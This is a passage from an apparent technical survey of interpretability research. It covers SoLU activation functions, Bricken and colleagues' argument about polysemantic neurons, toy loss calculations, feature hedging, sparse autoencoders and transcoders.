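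Performance on standard benchmarks was also similar overall, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training was less than 1 per cent slower, since computing a softmax takes little time compared with the layer's matrix multiplications. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

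### The blinded test of 660 neurons

Three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, the annotator saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the active tokens shaded by activation strength. The annotator had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The sample had 60 neurons from each SoLU model and each ordinary model, at five model sizes.

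| Model | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The difference in the four smaller sizes is too large and consistent to be chance. At the largest size, 50 billion parameters, the share of interpretable neurons rises from 33 to 42 per cent, or from 20 to 25 out of 60. If the two models were equally interpretable, samples of this size would still differ by five or more neurons over a third of the time. Elhage and colleagues describe this gain as small but real, but the test is also compatible with no gain.

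SoLU was meant for large models, but it helped least in the largest one the researchers tested, and they don't know why. Neurons in that model seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, so perhaps two minutes was not long enough to recognise them. In that case the neurons might still be monosemantic. Something about training very deep models may also weaken SoLU's effect.

A control experiment suggests that some of the improvement may have come from the extra LayerNorm rather than from SoLU. The researchers trained one more 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and the annotators judged 60 of its neurons. The share judged interpretable was about halfway between those for the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Sixty neurons from one model are too few to say how much LayerNorm contributed.

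### How mixed features survive in weak activations

Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later came to think it improved performance at least partly by making superposition possible again. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so it gives the same result for a vector and a copy of it a hundred times smaller. If SoLU shrinks a vector because its activity is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again.

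For example, SoLU reduces the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, a pattern spread over four neurons, to $(0.44, -0.06, 0.44, -0.06)$. These numbers have mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.25, so LayerNorm turns them back into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. With the concentrated input $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, SoLU followed by LayerNorm gives about $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$. Both final vectors have length 2, so LayerNorm has removed the advantage in length that SoLU gave the concentrated one.

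The same is true in general. The softmax divides every neuron's activation by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the neurons have in common:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The model would therefore make the same predictions if the activation function were $x\,e^{x}$, which is applied to each neuron separately. The softmax denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm.

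The exponential still widens the gap between inputs of 4 and 1 to a ratio of about 80 to 1, and LayerNorm preserves that ratio apart from a shift. A feature with its own neuron therefore drowns out fainter patterns, but when no such feature is present, LayerNorm amplifies whatever faint pattern is left. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this creates roughly two tiers of features, one aligned with neurons and one spread across them.

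In the blinded test, the annotators saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where spread-out features are faintest, but the rest of the model receives the activations from after it. One annotator was less willing to ignore weak activations and accepted only about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40 per cent. All three accepted about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. This pattern fits the account above, because the annotators would have had little to disagree about if SoLU had already made most weak activations too faint to see.

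The researchers then looked for the hidden features directly by comparing texts across the whole range of a neuron's activations. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to left or right. The check was informal, since he knew which examples were which and tested only one neuron. But the researchers had the same impression from various other neurons that had looked interpretable, and the algebra gives a reason to expect this result.

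Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations, such as those using SoLU. They no longer consider top activations a good guide for choosing between architectures, and refer readers to Bricken and colleagues, who sample from the full range of activations.

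The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to explain, at least in models up to 40 layers, but weak evidence that the neurons became monosemantic.

### Can interpretability come free?

The hidden features suggest a more general objection to building interpretability into a model. Training already pushes the network to use its neurons in whatever way lowers the loss. If that means storing more features than there are neurons, a network of the same size can give each neuron a single feature only by dropping some useful features, which raises the loss. When a redesigned network has cleaner neurons and the same loss, the features that made the original neurons look mixed have probably moved somewhere harder to see.

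SoLU's history matches this closely. Performance fell when the activation function discouraged features from sharing neurons and recovered when LayerNorm made sharing possible again. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the first real evidence, though circumstantial, for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemanticity. It is circumstantial because LayerNorm could have improved performance in another way, such as by making training easier, as they had originally expected.

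The objection depends on mixed neurons helping the network, but in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues and of Lecomte and colleagues, some don't. An activation function could remove this kind of mixing without hurting performance. The objection also depends on the network's size being fixed, and a wider layer could make room for some of the displaced features. So the objection is strong where neurons are scarce, as they probably are in ordinary language models, but it doesn't show that every gain in interpretability must reduce performance.

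*Softmax Linear Units* says that SoLU may involve a trade-off but still calls it a net gain, mostly for practical reasons. Before SoLU, its designers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model. In SoLU models they easily understood many neurons in early layers, including three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Many of the early neurons join up words that the tokeniser has split, such as "Trend" and "ing". Neurons in middle layers represent more abstract things, and one responds to numbers only when they count people. Some late neurons do the reverse of the early ones and help to write a word out one token at a time. One of these is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

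In a one-layer model, the researchers could also check an explanation of a neuron without relying on the texts that activate it. Apart from complications due to LayerNorm, each neuron affects the predictions only by raising or lowering the scores of particular next tokens, and the weights show which ones. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as jumbled letters and digits. Its weights raise the scores of mixed-case tokens and reduce those of common English words, as expected for a neuron that responds to base64.

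Neurons also "split" as models grew. A neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model had several counterparts in a larger one, each for a specific character such as "3". This suggests that a larger model will use some of its extra neurons for finer distinctions, rather than using them all to separate features that a smaller model had mixed.

The claim of a net gain is convincing for exploring a model. A neuron whose strong activations have a clear meaning is a useful place to start, even if its weak activations are mixed. But a researcher who wants to show that a model does not represent something needs to know about every feature that affects the output. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. They also warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly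 believe they had understood everything. SoLU may therefore be worse than no intervention for showing that a model does not represent something.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the episode as a warning about constraining a single part of a network. Training still favours compressing information, and another part may undo the constraint, as LayerNorm did here. The survey gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through weight sparsity, which fixes most connections at zero.

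### What researchers have tried since

Researchers used SoLU only briefly. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automatic method of describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer, because SoLU neurons were supposed to be easier to interpret. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says the method is limited because it works only for SoLU transformers, which it calls uncommon. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues explained why they had set aside architectural approaches in favour of dictionary learning.

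SoLU and GeLU models can also differ internally despite having similar loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared small models of both kinds by stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. If the combined model works well, the later layers can use what the early ones represent, once it has passed through the map. The study found an asymmetry between the two kinds of model, and differences in what their layers can express that are hard to detect from benchmark performance.

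Other attempts to make neurons interpretable have used automated scores instead of human annotators. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons, and reports higher scores for models trained with different activation functions, including a sparse one. In GPT-2, an ordinary model, GPT-4 explained just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons well enough to score 0.8. Even that score means only that the explanation covers most of what a neuron does at its strongest activations, so a higher score could have the same weakness as the SoLU test.

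*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) trains models with a mechanism that switches off some of their own units. The neurons received higher explanation scores than those of an ordinary model. One test task, working out which person a sentence refers to, required 30 connections in the network instead of 79. However, perplexity rose by up to 20 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by as much as 0.18 nats. This is far more than the difference of about 0.01 nats between SoLU models with LayerNorm and ordinary ones, though the models are too different for a close comparison.

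Most recent work on sparse activations has a different aim, which is to make models faster. A computer can skip the calculations for a neuron whose activation is exactly zero. The simplest method combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, an addition to the loss that grows with the size of the activations:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\cdot\text{average of } |h|$$

Here $h$ is the vector of the neurons' activations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like SoLU, the penalty favours activity concentrated in a few neurons. Ignoring the averaging, the vector $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ has a penalty of 4, while $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which has the same length, has a penalty of 8.

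In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) tested this method on gated MLPs in models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active per token without a penalty, and fewer than 30 with the penalty they recommend. The recommended penalty changed mean accuracy on seven benchmark tasks by at most 0.3 percentage points at any model size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a slightly stronger penalty raised cross-entropy by no more than 2 per cent, but performance began to suffer when fewer than about 0.5 per cent of neurons were active.

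The average number of active neurons also fell as the models grew, from 39 in the smallest to 24 in the largest. This is encouraging because SoLU's benefit had faded with size, but the results are not directly comparable, since Cetin and colleagues counted active neurons while the SoLU annotators judged what neurons meant.

The penalty lets the number of active neurons vary from token to token. Fragments of web addresses activate few neurons, while words that carry a lot of information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activate many. The highest counts are often more than ten times the average. A hard limit would prevent this. Korznikov and colleagues imposed one on a small transformer and found that it raised AutoInterp scores well beyond what greater width achieved.

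Sparse activations can also be added late in training. Many current models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that almost never outputs exactly zero. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) start from a partly trained model and replace SiLU with a function that matches it for positive inputs and is zero for negative ones. They then continue training with an L1 penalty whose weight, $\lambda$, rises by 3 per cent at each step if too few activations are zero and falls by about as much if too many are.

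One version of Lomeli and colleagues' method raised the loss by 0.93 per cent, or about 0.02 nats, when 90 per cent of the gate's outputs were zero. That version needs a special gate from the start of training, but they also applied their approach to Qwen3-1.7B, an existing open model. Sparse neurons may therefore not require training a model from scratch, although in the main experiments the adaptation used more text than the original training had.

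Some models are very sparse because of their activation function alone. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two that use ReLU², which squares the output of ReLU. Squaring favours concentrated activations, much as SoLU's exponential does. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of activations that were zero rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, it was about 93 per cent.

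Exact zeros avoid SoLU's problem, because no later rescaling can recover a pattern from neurons that are all at zero. But training can also use rescaling to evade an L1 penalty. Halving a neuron's activations and doubling its out-weights halves that neuron's penalty without changing the layer's output. Weight decay, which is commonly used to keep weights small, limits how far training can do this.

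Even when few neurons are active at a time, each one can still have several meanings. If 30 of 5,632 neurons are active at a time, an average neuron is active on about one token in 190, or more than 5,000 times in a million tokens, so several rare and unrelated features could share it. Jermyn and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made toy networks more monosemantic, but those networks had more neurons than features. The large sparse models show that language models can work well with few neurons active, but finding out whether those neurons are monosemantic still requires examining their weak activations as well as their strong ones.

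## Can neurons stay polysemantic when only one may fire?

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can still respond to unrelated things when only one is active at a time. This was the most extreme of several ways they tried to keep activations sparse during training. It rules out superposition, because a feature spread across several neurons needs several of them to be active together. The finding persuaded them to give up on building monosemantic neurons into language models.

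They published too little about this experiment for outsiders to check it, though outsiders can check the argument that came with it. They describe the experiment in a few sentences of the main text and, in a note on contributions, credit Brian Chen with running it. They don't give the size of the models, the width of the layer, the loss or an example of a mixed neuron, or explain how Chen judged the neurons. In the note, they also write that neurons "typically" fired in isolation, which is a weaker claim than the one in the main text.

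### The argument against changing the architecture

Bricken and colleagues had expected monosemantic models to predict text badly, but thought that even bad ones would be useful for research. They came to believe that the approach faced a deeper problem, for the following reasons:

1. If at most one neuron is active at a time, the layer has no superposition.
2. Its neurons can be polysemantic anyway, because cross-entropy can be lower when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one feature exactly and ignores the others.
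3. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the ambiguous neurons.
4. Developers train language models with cross-entropy, so changing the architecture will not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

The word "fully" in the conclusion allows for a model in which most neurons are monosemantic. The second step needs the most support, and Bricken and colleagues give a small example for it.

### One neuron and four features

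Suppose a text contains four features, A, B, C and D. They are equally common, they never occur together, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and no other way to tell which feature is present, so it can make only two predictions. The cross-entropy on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

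If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, for a loss of zero. When the neuron is off, the model can only assign probability 1/3 to each of B, C and D, for a loss of $\ln 3$. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, so the average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or about 0.82.

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model is always left with two equally likely tokens, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. This is lower than the loss when the neuron fires on only one feature. A neuron that is on half the time carries a full bit of information about the next token, while one that is on a quarter of the time carries about 0.81 bits. The extra information lowers the cross-entropy loss whether or not A and B are related.

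### What happens with more neurons

Bricken and colleagues' calculation covers only one neuron. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of language are not theirs, but use the same assumptions, including that at most one neuron fires at a time.

With two neurons the layer has three possible states, because one neuron, the other, or neither may fire. If one neuron fires on A and the other on B, neither fires on C or D, so those two features share a state and the loss is $\tfrac12 \ln 2$, or about 0.35. If one neuron fires on both A and B and the other on C, only D leaves both neurons silent, and the loss is the same. With three neurons the layer has four states, one for each feature.

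| Neurons | Loss if every neuron is pure | Lowest loss with a mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.35 |

The same thing happens with more features. With 100 features and 49 neurons, pure neurons leave 51 features to share the silent state, for a loss of 2.01. Assigning two features to each state lowers the loss to 0.69. The advantage of mixing disappears at 98 neurons, and at 99 pure neurons reach zero loss. In this example, cross-entropy favours mixed neurons only when there are too few neurons for the features.

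But even with enough neurons, the pure solution is not always better. If A and B predicted the same token, they could share a neuron without making the model's predictions worse, however wide the layer was. The same is true if another part of the model, such as attention, already distinguishes them.

Real neurons also vary in how strongly they activate, which gives them another way to mix features. For example, one neuron could have activation $a = 0$ for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, and the four tokens could receive scores of $0$, $2a-1$, $4a-4$ and $6a-9$. The correct token always scores highest. At $a = 2$, the scores are 0, 3, 4 and 3. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so this one neuron does about as well as three pure ones. A real network may not be able to control activations so precisely, but cross-entropy does not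 discourage this solution.

### Does language always have more features than neurons?

A language model that may use only one neuron at a time will almost certainly have too few neurons. The features in the example never occur together, but a real token has many features at once. It might be a past-tense verb in a French legal document. With one active neuron, the layer needs a separate neuron for every combination of features. Ten independent yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. If several neurons could be active together, ten neurons would be enough for ten features.

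Even a layer with a neuron for every combination would be hard to interpret, because each neuron would stand for a whole situation rather than one property of it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same problem in dictionaries. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly but have no structure worth studying. The one-neuron experiment is therefore poor evidence about layers in which eight or thirty neurons can be active, which are the layers someone would want to build.

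Such layers may still have too few neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained increasingly large dictionaries on their 512-neuron layer and kept finding new, rarer latents, up to a dictionary of 131,072 latents. They took this as a sign that the layer had more features to find. They also allow that there may be no correct number of features, and some of the new latents may only divide old features more finely.

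A shortage of neurons doesn't have to make every neuron polysemantic. Suppose that only one neuron may fire at a time, and that features never occur together but differ in how common they are. $N$ neurons then have $N+1$ states, counting the one where none fires. At the lowest loss, any feature present on more than $1/(N+1)$ of tokens has a state to itself. If it shared a state with another feature, some other state would be used less often than the common feature occurs, and moving the other feature there would lower the loss.

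For example, a layer of 4,096 neurons might represent 100,000 features, with the frequency of the $i$th most common feature proportional to $1/i$. The 680 or so most common features each have their own neuron, and the others share the rest, at about 29 to a neuron. Roughly one neuron in six is therefore pure. Bricken and colleagues' argument still holds here, since the layer is far from fully monosemantic, but the pure neurons represent the most common features.

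### Later models with more than one active unit

Researchers have since used cross-entropy to train very sparse language models, though less sparse than Chen's. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) restricted the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons. In all but the last two layers, only 64 of the stream's 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions could be active on a token. They measured how widely each dimension's activation was spread over the vocabulary, using an entropy that is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation. In the earliest layers of an ordinary model the entropy was about 9.4, equivalent to an even spread over about 12,000 tokens. In the sparse models it was between 6 and 7, equivalent to 400 to 1,100 tokens. The wider of the two sparse models had lower entropy, as expected from the argument from shortage.

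This shows that the units became more selective, but they may still be polysemantic, because several hundred tokens can cover many unrelated meanings. The models also performed worse. In the largest, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, an increase in loss of about 0.22 nats. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy on other tasks as largely on par with ordinary models, but on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 64 to 33 per cent, not far above guessing.

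The 2026 model of Korznikov and colleagues is more encouraging for the architectural route. It allows eight active neurons in each wide layer and reached an AutoInterp score of 0.866. Neurons can evidently become much easier to describe even when the model is trained with cross-entropy. Neither study repeated the test with a single active neuron, and neither claims that every unit is monosemantic.

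### Does mean squared error avoid the problem?

Dictionary latents would be no better than neurons if every sparse network mixed features. Bricken and colleagues argue that dictionaries can avoid this because they learn from a different loss, the mean squared error (MSE) between the model's activations and their reconstruction. They say monosemantic and polysemantic solutions can have the same MSE, and that for some distributions of feature importance the monosemantic one has a lower MSE.

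The four features from before show the difference, though Bricken and colleagues do not work this case out. The target is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. The best output for each state of the neuron is the average of the targets it covers. If the neuron fires only on A, the output when it is off is $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which has a squared error of $\tfrac23$. The neuron is off three quarters of the time and the error is otherwise zero, so the average error is 0.5. If the neuron fires on A and B, the squared error is always 0.5, so the mixed neuron no longer has an advantage.

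With unequal frequencies the two losses can even disagree. Suppose that A is present on 34 per cent of tokens and the others on 22 per cent each:

| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The mixed neuron still gives lower cross-entropy, but the pure one now gives lower squared error. So the contrast that Bricken and colleagues draw between the two losses is real. However, the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues showed that a tie in loss removes a reason to mix features without giving a reason to separate them. Bricken and colleagues add that later work on more realistic tasks suggests even that tie was specific to the task.

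Training with MSE doesn't keep units monosemantic either when there are fewer units than features. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features to minimise squared error, and their neurons became polysemantic as the features grew rarer.

Korznikov and colleagues saw the same in a layer that had learned from language. They trained an ordinary MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, using only MSE, to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 neurons in the larger one. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", time expressions after "upon" and the word "again" after "together". A dictionary limits how many neurons can be active, but neither experiment did, so they show only that MSE alone is not enough to make neurons monosemantic.

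Dictionaries trained for both low MSE and sparsity pose the more direct challenge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two features with orthogonal directions. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned only one of them. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

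The feature frequencies explain why. The first feature was present on a quarter of inputs, and the second on a fifth of those. If we ignore biases, a pure latent makes no error when the first feature is alone and a squared error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.05. Tilting the latent slightly towards the second feature adds a small error when the first is alone but removes more when both are present, so the average falls to about 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the second feature never appeared on its own and including it did not make the latent fire more often.

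Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. They also found it with features that tended not to occur together, where the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. The same thing happens in the example of Bricken and colleagues, where the four features never occur together. When the neuron that fires only on A turns on, the best output changes from $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ to $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Its out-vector is the difference, $(1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, which contains all four features even though the neuron responds to only one.

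An SAE with a latent for each of two correlated features learned them correctly, so the remedy is again more units. Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. The effect was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank as the dictionaries grew, but it was still present at 65,536 latents. Allowing too few active latents can cause similar problems, according to *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on SAEs trained on artificial data with correlated features. The one-neuron experiment used the strictest form of this limit, allowing only one neuron to fire.

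Hedging is usually milder than the mixing of citations with Korean text, since a latent that mostly represents one feature and partly another is still fairly easy to describe. But like the mixed neuron in the cross-entropy example, hedging occurs because a unit can lower the loss by representing features that have no unit of their own.

Dictionaries that don't rely on MSE also provide some evidence. In Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to keep the language model's predictions the same when the SAE's output replaced the original activations. They measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the dictionary cannot affect. If cross-entropy by itself made units polysemantic, these latents should have been harder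 to interpret than ordinary ones, but the paper reports no loss of interpretability.

The version that Braun and colleagues describe as about as interpretable as an ordinary SAE also had to reconstruct activations in later layers, so it still partly relied on squared error. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) combined KL divergence with MSE in a short final stage of training and found that some measures of interpretability improved and others did not, depending on the type of SAE and the task. Neither result suggests that the choice of loss matters as much as Bricken and colleagues supposed.

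## How does dictionary learning find more units than there are neurons?

Dictionary learning can find more units than there are neurons because only a few of those units are active on any one token. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers per token. Finding the strengths of 4,096 features from those numbers means solving 512 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. But if nearly all the unknowns are zero, usually only one solution has so few nonzero values.

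Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies this kind of recovery. If $K$ of $N$ possible features are active and the features have random directions, the number of neurons needed to recover them grows roughly as $K\ln(N/K)$. For $N = 131{,}072$, this is about 176 when 20 features are active and about 1,300 when 200 are. Ignoring a constant factor, 512 neurons are enough to recover 20 active features, but not 200.

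### Three features in two neurons

A layer with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it represents three features with directions 120 degrees apart, the arrangement that Shi and colleagues used to illustrate superposition:

$$d_1 = (1, 0),\quad d_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87),\quad d_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

Suppose also that the activations are $(2, 2)$ when no feature is present. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the activations become $(1.5, 2.87)$. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features and the second neuron's with two, so both neurons are polysemantic.

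The strengths $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1.5, 0.5)$ both produce these activations. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount $t$ to every strength leaves the activations unchanged. All solutions of the form $(t, 1+t, t)$ therefore have the same reconstruction error. If no strength may be negative, the sparsest solution is $t = 0$, where only one feature is active. The sum of the strengths, $1 + 3t$, is also smallest there, so a penalty on the sum selects the same solution.

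An SAE can find this solution in one step. It subtracts $(2, 2)$ from the activations, which leaves $(-0.5, 0.87)$, and takes the dot product with each direction. The results are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, 1 and 0. To reconstruct the activations, the SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to $(2, 2)$, which gives $(1.5, 2.87)$ again.

The method is less accurate when features occur together. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two latents activate, but at half the correct strength. A slower method that tried different combinations would find the exact strengths, $(1, 1, 0)$.

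Bricken and colleagues used an SAE instead of one of the slower dictionary learning methods, partly because an SAE can learn from far more data. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself cannot use. Exact recovery is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the model can't be doing it. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as one at separating features.

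### Training a sparse autoencoder

In the general case, the encoder turns the activations $x$ into latents $f$, and the decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the latents' directions. In the example, the rows of $W_e$ were the same three directions, $b_d$ was $(2, 2)$ and $b_e$ was zero. Training has to find all these numbers from the activations alone, without a list of features. It does so by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the latents, averaged over many tokens:

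$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A latent's encoder and decoder vectors don't have to match. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents had similar decoder vectors, their encoder vectors were tilted away from each other, which helps keep one latent from activating on another's inputs.

SAEs fix the length of every decoder column at 1, so training cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate, as it can with neurons. The penalty still makes latent activations too small. For a single feature of strength $s$ and a latent with activation $a$, the loss is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 produces an activation of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 produces none.

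TopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the $K$ largest latents on each token and setting the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the sparsity directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. But every token gets the same number of latents, however much information it carries. JumpReLU, a third option, sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

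Some latents stop activating during training, and because an inactive ReLU has zero gradient, ordinary training cannot revive them. Bricken and colleagues dealt with these dead latents by resampling them at four points in training:

1. They identified the latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and picked one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss. An input with three times the loss was nine times as likely to be picked.
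3. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder vectors towards that input, but made the encoder vector only a fifth as long as the average for live latents, so that the revived latent would activate weakly at first.

Each revived latent therefore starts where the dictionary reconstructs activations poorly. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler method, in which a small extra loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. This adds about 10 per cent to the computation needed for training, and in the paper's experiments it kept the number of dead latents from growing.

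### A transcoder is a wide, sparse MLP layer

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its input $x$ is the MLP layer's input and its target is the layer's output:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d\,\text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) + b_d)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Apart from the constants, the expression in the inner brackets is the formula for an MLP layer, $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$. A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer trained to imitate a narrower and denser one. Each latent has an in-vector and an out-vector, as a neuron does. A transcoder's expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the residual stream, which is the same quantity as an ordinary layer's width multiplier. For example, the model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, so its width multiplier is 4. A transcoder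 with 4,096 latents would replace this layer with one whose width multiplier is 32.

The two remedies for polysemanticity are similar in that both can produce a wide layer in which few units are active. They differ in training: a transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of an already trained layer by minimizing squared error, while a wide layer built into the model learns from next-token prediction together with the rest of the model. A transcoder can also match the original layer's outputs without computing them in the same way.

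An SAE trained on neuron activations describes what the layer has computed, but the nonlinearity separates the SAE's latents from the layer's input. A transcoder skips the neurons, so its in-vectors show directly which directions in the residual stream activate each latent.

### The 2023 experiment on 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues used a very small model, with one attention block and one MLP layer, so they could train many dictionaries on it and check the results closely. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset, and then trained SAEs on about 8 billion of the MLP layer's activations. The smallest SAE had 512 latents, an expansion factor of 1, and the largest had 131,072, a factor of 256. Training the SAEs on more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

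The researchers studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. On a test set of 100 million examples, 168 of these latents never activated and another 292 activated less than once in a million examples. Almost none of the 292 were interpretable, and the researchers considered them an artefact of training. They left both groups, about 11 per cent of the dictionary, out of the human ratings. Including these latents would have lowered the scores somewhat, but they are far too few to close the gap between the medians, which were 12 for latents and 0 for neurons on a scale that went up to 14.

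Automated tests gave the same result as the human annotator. Explanations written by Anthropic's Claude predicted activations on new text better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to predict which next tokens a unit made more likely, and was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance would give 50. The second test is especially useful because SAE training never uses a latent's effect on the model's predictions. If an explanation based on a latent's inputs also fits its effect on the output, the latent probably reflects something the model does.

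Some latents would have been almost impossible to find by looking at neurons. One responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

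Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that 92 per cent of latents were spread over more than ten neurons. Superposition would produce this pattern, but so would features that are merely not aligned with individual neurons.

A dictionary could also find patterns in the text that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The original latents therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the text.

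Larger dictionaries did not always separate unrelated features more cleanly. One had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The L1 penalty may encourage this, since one latent for "the" in physics can incur a smaller penalty than separate latents for "the" and for physics. But Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model itself represents some of these combinations as single features, because doing so lets it predict the next word more precisely.

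A one-layer model is a poor guide to large models, so results from deeper models matter. Bricken and colleagues cite parallel work, also from 2023, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a six-layer model. Latents from the residual stream and from an MLP layer were substantially more interpretable than neurons, according to automated scores.

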